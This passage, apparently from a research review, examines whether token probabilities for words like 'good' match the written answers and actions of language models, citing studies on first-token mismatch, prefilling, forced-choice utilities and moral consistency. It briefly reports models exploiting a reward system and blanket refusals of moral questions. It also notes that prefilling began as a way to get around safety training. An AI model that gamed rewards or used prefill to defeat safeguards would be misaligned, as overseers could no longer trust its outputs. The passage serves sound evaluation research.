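where the sum runs over n control items unrelated to ceilings. If "A low ceiling is" scores 0.9 in the first copy and 0.1 in the twin, and control items average 0.5 and 0.3, the effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Subtracting the controls removes a general shift towards "good". A frame about someone else's taste, such as "Lucy thinks a low ceiling is", would show whether the model now predicts the same preference for everyone.

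Training a model to answer A or B would not necessarily change its score for "good" against "bad". By the reasoning of Razin and colleagues, the score would not move if the model's hidden representations stayed fixed, so any effect has to come from a change in how the model represents low ceilings. If the choices changed but the score did not, the model would have acquired a disposition that does not show in its evaluative words.

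## Comparison with written answers and behaviour

Users of an assistant see its text and actions, not its probabilities, so Premise 7 requires word scores to predict what a model writes and does. In chat models, the option with the highest first-token probability is often not the one the model goes on to choose. Researchers can remove much of this mismatch by measuring the probabilities at a better point in the reply. Behaviour in longer tasks is harder to predict, and even a model's written choices can be a poor guide to it. Most of the evidence concerns option letters, and only some of it applies to words such as "good".

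### First tokens and written answers

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six instruction-tuned models 414 survey questions about public issues, each with the options in ten different orders. The first-token answer was the option letter with the highest log-probability, and refusing to answer was one of the options. A classifier trained on hand-labelled replies identified the written answers with 99% accuracy. The first-token and written answers differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and in 13.3% for the largest. The Mistral models generally had fewer mismatches.

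The table shows the results in percent for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

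Refusals caused much of the mismatch on the survey questions. The smallest Llama 2 model refused to answer 51.4% of them, and the largest refused fewer than 10%. The smallest model also refused every exam question in the subject "moral scenarios", although its first-token probabilities still ranked the options. A study that used only those probabilities would have reported moral judgments even though the model refused to give any. However, a considerable share of the mismatches did not involve refusals.

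Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six, but an example that ended in "Answer: C" increased it for most of them. With this example, the largest Llama 2 model's first-token answer was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the single-letter instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly.

In a follow-up study, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether first-token or written answers are more stable when a question changes in ways that should not matter. They measured stability by entropy, which is 0 bits if a model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two. When they changed the order of the options, the entropy was 1.04 for first-token answers and 0.68 for written answers in Llama 2 7B, and 0.87 and 0.56 in Gemma 7B. It was 0.52 for both in Mistral 7B v0.2, which had few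 mismatches between the two kinds of answer. In Gemma and the smaller Llama, written answers also depended less on the option letter than first-token answers that had been corrected for letter bias.

Consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate, and refusals can inflate consistency. On the survey questions, a model that refused in all ten orders would count as perfectly consistent. This may partly explain why the smallest Llama 2 model, which often refused, was far more consistent in its written answers than in its first-token answers. The exam results are better evidence for written answers, because there the written answers were also more often correct.

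### Why the first token misleads

An assistant often opens its reply with a word such as "Sure" or "I" rather than with the answer. Answer-word probabilities at the start of the reply therefore describe replies that begin with the answer, which the model may almost never write.

Suppose a model starts with "Sure" 97% of the time and then chooses option A in 80% of those replies. It starts directly with "A" 1% of the time and with "B" 2% of the time. The overall probability of choosing A is

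$$0.97 \times 0.80 + 0.01 = 0.786$$

B's first-token probability is twice A's, but the model chooses A in nearly four out of five replies. The answer mass is only 0.03, so the model rarely starts a reply with either letter. Rescaling the two probabilities to add up to 1 would hide this.

A first token can look like an answer without being one. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article. Likewise, "good" may come first only because the assistant opens with "Good question".

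More recent models still strongly favour particular first tokens. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin answers with each of the 20 most likely first tokens. The instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B put nearly all its probability on one first token, but its answers were correct about as often with the others. In a base model the probabilities were less concentrated, and accuracy fell from 70.0% with the most likely first token to 55.3% with the twentieth. A tuned model's first token may therefore reflect a stylistic habit more than a judgment about the question.

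Llama 2 models start their answers with a space, and Gemma 7B usually repeats "Answer:", so *Look at the Text* read the second token for Llama and the third for Gemma. This made the answers only slightly more stable, and they remained less stable than the written ones.

Leaving out the chat template avoids the opening, but the score then measures how the model completes a sentence rather than how the assistant answers a user.

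### Writing the start of the answer

One remedy is prefilling, in which the researcher writes the first words of the assistant's reply and the model continues it. Cappelletti and colleagues used the prefill "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" with eight instruction-tuned models on 14 sets of questions. For some models, they also checked how often the most likely token in the whole vocabulary was a valid option letter. The table shows MMLU results in percent. Accuracy is based on the most likely option letter, even if another token was more likely.

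| Model | Valid first token | With prefilling | Accuracy | With prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5 | 99.3 | 63.1 | 68.4 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9 | 97.0 | 68.9 | 69.1 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6 | 61.9 | 65.1 | 66.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7 | 41.2 | 76.4 | 79.7 |

Without prefilling, Llama 3.1 would rarely have started its reply with a letter, but the most likely letter was still correct 63.1% of the time. First-token probabilities can therefore be informative even when they predict the reply poorly. Even with prefilling, Phi-4 would usually have started with something other than a letter.

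On Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, prefilling raised the accuracy of seven of the eight models, for example from 83.4% to 93.2% for Phi-4, but lowered Gemma 7B's from 77.5% to 64.3%. Overall, adding "Please answer only with" and the list of options to the prompt was less reliable than prefilling.

Prefilling began as a way to get around safety training, since a model that has apparently started to comply often continues. This is a problem for research on values, because a prefilled answer to a sensitive question may be one the assistant would normally refuse to give. Models may also treat the inserted words as not their own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) lists cues that can reveal the insertion, such as a style that doesn't match the model's. A short, neutral opening probably contains fewer of these cues, but researchers should still report how often the model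 refuses without the prefill.

### Probabilities at the deciding token

A researcher can also let the model write freely and read the probabilities at the token where it commits to an option. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, prove that this gives the same result on average as counting the model's choices. Let g be the text before the deciding token, and b_g(j) the probability of option j at that token, rescaled so that the options add up to 1. The overall probability of choosing j is then

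$$P(j) = \sum_g P(g)\,b_g(j)$$

The result follows from averaging over everything the model might write first, if the researcher samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. In the "Sure" example, a first-token score uses only the 3% of replies that begin with a letter.

Reading the probability of an answer instead of recording a sampled choice also removes the randomness of the final draw, so the result varies only with the preceding text. This makes little difference to the randomness if that text already determines the answer, as it may after long reasoning.

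Sun and Zhang asked GPT-4o to choose between Pampers nappies, Huggies nappies and neither at 16 different prices for Pampers, with 1,000 replies per price. At least 92% of the replies began with "I", as in "I would choose", and the deciding token came at position 6.3 on average. The demand curve based on probabilities was almost indistinguishable from the one based on choices. Buchanan and Foster had not made this comparison for any model in their work on portfolios.

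The average variance was 0.0046 for the probabilities and 0.1109 for the choices, so counting choices would take about 24 times as many replies for the same precision. Estimating price sensitivity took up to 20 times less computation with probabilities. With GPT-5.2, using probabilities took about one-sixth as many replies. This is strong evidence that probabilities can replace repeated choices within one prompt, but not that either would stay the same in a different prompt.

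### Moral choices in several wordings

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, tried to make their measure independent of the wording of both the answer and the question. They define the likelihood of an action a in a scenario x as the total probability of all replies that express a choice of that action:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c(a)} P(s \mid x)$$

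Here c(a) is the set of replies that mean the same thing, such as "A" and "I would choose option A". There are too many possible replies to list, and some interfaces returned no probabilities, so the researchers sampled replies and used rules to sort them. They asked about each scenario in six ways, using three question formats with the actions in either order. The model had to choose A or B, repeat one of the actions, or answer "yes" or "no" when asked if it preferred one over the other.

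Averaging over the six forms can obscure the difference between uncertainty and inconsistency. A model that always chooses the first action in three forms and the second in the other three is certain within each form but inconsistent across them. Its average is 0.5, the same as that of a model evenly split in all six forms, which is uncertain but consistent. Scherrer and colleagues therefore report uncertainty within each form separately from consistency across forms. Their consistency index is 1 minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each form's probabilities and the overall average. With natural logarithms, it is 0.31 for the first model and 1 for the second.

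"Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs" tested 28 models on 687 scenarios with an obvious answer and 680 without one. In the obvious cases, such as stopping for a pedestrian, most models chose the common-sense action. In the ambiguous ones, most were uncertain. Some of the models that were uncertain in obvious cases gave different answers when the question was worded differently, so a score from only one wording could have made them look certain.

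There were exceptions to both patterns. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024), a summary of the results, reports that 11 of the 28 models chose to fake a foul in a basketball game. Several large proprietary models also shared clear preferences in the ambiguous scenarios. Shi and Scherrer suggest that training on human preferences may have instilled these shared preferences. All these results describe written choices in hypothetical cases, so they are a better check on word probabilities than on behaviour.

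### General principles and concrete cases

A model's choices can also depart from the principles it endorses. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) poses 23 general questions and several concrete cases for each. GPT-4.1, for example, answered that sacrificing one life to save five is morally acceptable, and it chose to have a self-driving car swerve and hit one person instead of five. But when swerving would hit two people instead of five, it chose not to swerve.

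Gu and colleagues asked each general question in ten paraphrased versions and calculated how often each model endorsed a given principle. They subtracted this from the proportion of concrete cases in which the model's choice followed the same principle. The average absolute difference was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For GPT-4.1, it ranged from 0.203 on fairness to 0.617 on reciprocity, which covers responses to how others behave. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, so they left it out of the comparison.

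These figures probably overstate the inconsistency. One general question is whether people value looks over money when choosing a partner, but in the concrete cases the model plays Peter or Kate and picks someone to date. It can hold a belief about people in general and still choose differently as Kate without contradicting itself. Also, if a model were evenly split on a principle, two independent sets of ten answers would differ by about 0.18 on average by chance alone.

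Wang and colleagues make the more basic objection that Gu and colleagues' study compares two kinds of stated preference. Gu and colleagues call the choices in concrete cases revealed preferences, but the car and its victims were hypothetical, so the model's answer had no consequences. Wang and colleagues' own study, *AI Revealed Preferences*, required models to carry out the tasks they chose.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared models' short and long answers to 1,360 everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether Emma should disclose her health status, which sets values like honesty and courage against privacy and independence. For the short answers, models chose between two actions, and the researchers estimated the strength of 301 values from these choices using TrueSkill, a method for rating players in team games. For the long answers, models listed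 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values they preferred most. Values that tended to appear earlier ranked higher.

The two rankings were only weakly correlated in all five families of models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Instruction and preference training improved the match only modestly. Rankings from lists of 5 arguments also poorly matched those from longer lists, so the long answers didn't provide a single standard for testing the short ones.

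Random error could explain part of this. If two measures have reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂, the correlation between them is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$$

If two measures had a true correlation of 0.8 and each had a reliability of 0.5, their observed correlation would be only 0.4. Nair and Wang found that even repeated long answers from the same model ranked the values somewhat differently, and that OLMo 7B was especially inconsistent.

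Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between the values models declared in a questionnaire and the values behind their choices in dilemmas. Random error is a less likely explanation for this result, because the choices of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or more and so contained little noise. The questionnaire and the dilemmas appear to measure different things.

### Forced choices as a guide to behaviour

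In *Utility Engineering*, the best-known study of forced choices, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers swapped the order of the options, counted the answers, and fitted a utility with mean μ and variance σ² to each outcome:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

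where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Larger models fitted this formula better. They also had fewer cycles, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples formed such a cycle.

Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time, which is well above chance if there are many paintings. These were still written answers, so the result doesn't show how the models would act.

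Other tests cast doubt on how coherent the preferences are. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) changed one side of a comparison in ordered steps. The models' answers followed a general trend in 77.2% of the sets of comparisons, but they passed the stricter test of never moving in the wrong direction in only 59.5% on average. So a model can rank most pairs sensibly and still contradict itself on small differences.

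A model's choices may also be coherent enough to predict accurately, yet have little influence on its later behaviour in a task. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the pairwise choices of seven models, and these rankings predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. Behavioural experiments using the rankings then showed a gap between the preferences in the rankings and the models' behaviour.

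*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions and used them to predict the final round of several games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff, while errors about the partner's payoff and environmental outcomes varied with the game and the model. The final round requires no planning for later rounds, so poor planning can't explain these errors. The preferences measured by questions therefore seem to differ from those that guided play.

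Requiring a model to do what it chooses gives the choice a consequence. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues offered 20 models a shorter and a longer version of the same task. When lengths were matched across tasks, the models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. In another experiment, a question whose honest answer the user would probably not welcome was rated 310 Elo points lower than an otherwise equal question, which corresponds to being chosen over it about 14% of the time.

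*Social Priors* (2026) combines this design with token probabilities. The model must pick task A or B on the first line and then complete it, and the researchers measure the probability of each letter with the tasks in both orders. The probabilities therefore describe a choice that determines which task the model must do. Half of the 60 tasks are creative and half are tedious, and versions of the same task differ in who benefits from it. A similar study could measure the probability of "good" after each task description and test whether it predicts which task the model picks.

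Behaviour is also an imperfect standard. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), 17 models made shopping decisions in more than 80,000 trials. Ratings, prices and persuasive nudges changed their choices far more than they changed people's. A model's purchase may therefore reflect the layout of a page more than a stable preference.

Payments can also make a model's choices hard to interpret. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) tested models that read letters with different content, and used virtual coins to make some choices more costly. The paper acknowledges that some models may simply have followed the coins, without weighing them against the content. Some also refused or exploited the reward system. A mismatch between a word score and one such action is therefore weak evidence against the score. A fair test needs many situations in which price, order and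 presentation vary independently.

### A poor measure or an unvoiced judgment

Word probabilities may disagree with what a model writes because they are a poor measure. They may be measured for an opening that the model would not write, or depend on where an option appears in the list. They may also reflect a judgment that the model was trained not to write. Refusals make this second explanation plausible, since a model can learn to decline a question without losing the information needed to answer it.

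Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices between outcomes implied it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They say the model may deny this preference if asked outright, and they think many forced choices reveal a value that a direct question misses. Alternatively, a model that must choose between two groups may rely on weak associations with country names, even though those associations play no part in its other decisions.

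When token probabilities disagree with a model's written answer, researchers can first check whether the disagreement depends on where they read the probabilities. If it disappears at the deciding token of a freely written reply, the first-token score was a poor measure of the answer. If it appears only after a prefilled opening, it may reflect a judgment that the model's replies normally leave out, or one that the opening itself produced.

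If token probabilities reveal a judgment that a model holds but does not write, that judgment should also stay the same when the wording and order change. The results for the smallest Llama 2 model give little support for this idea. When the options in the exam questions were reordered, its first-token answers varied about as much as an even split between two options, which suggests that the probabilities often did not reflect a stable view of the content.

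Researchers also need to know how large a score can be when there is nothing to judge. They could test this by asking a model to choose between two invented words or two identical outcomes. If the resulting scores are as large as those on sensitive topics, then the scores on sensitive topics are not evidence of a hidden view.

A stronger test would train two copies of a model to have opposite preferences about low ceilings, then train both to decline to give opinions about flats. If the scores for "good" still differed between the copies, word probabilities could reveal a preference that a model doesn't state. If the scores no longer differed but the copies still chose different flats, the measure would have missed the preference.

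Changing a model's internal activity could show whether the same representation affects both its words and its actions. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* used choices between tasks to find a direction in the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. Pushing the activity along this direction changed which tasks the models chose. A similar experiment for evaluative words would find a direction that predicts the log-odds of "good" against "bad", then push the activity along it while the model works on a task that doesn't ask whether anything is good or bad. If the model's decisions shifted the same way as its words, the log-odds would be tied to something that guides behaviour, but if only the words changed, the direction would affect only how the model talks about value.
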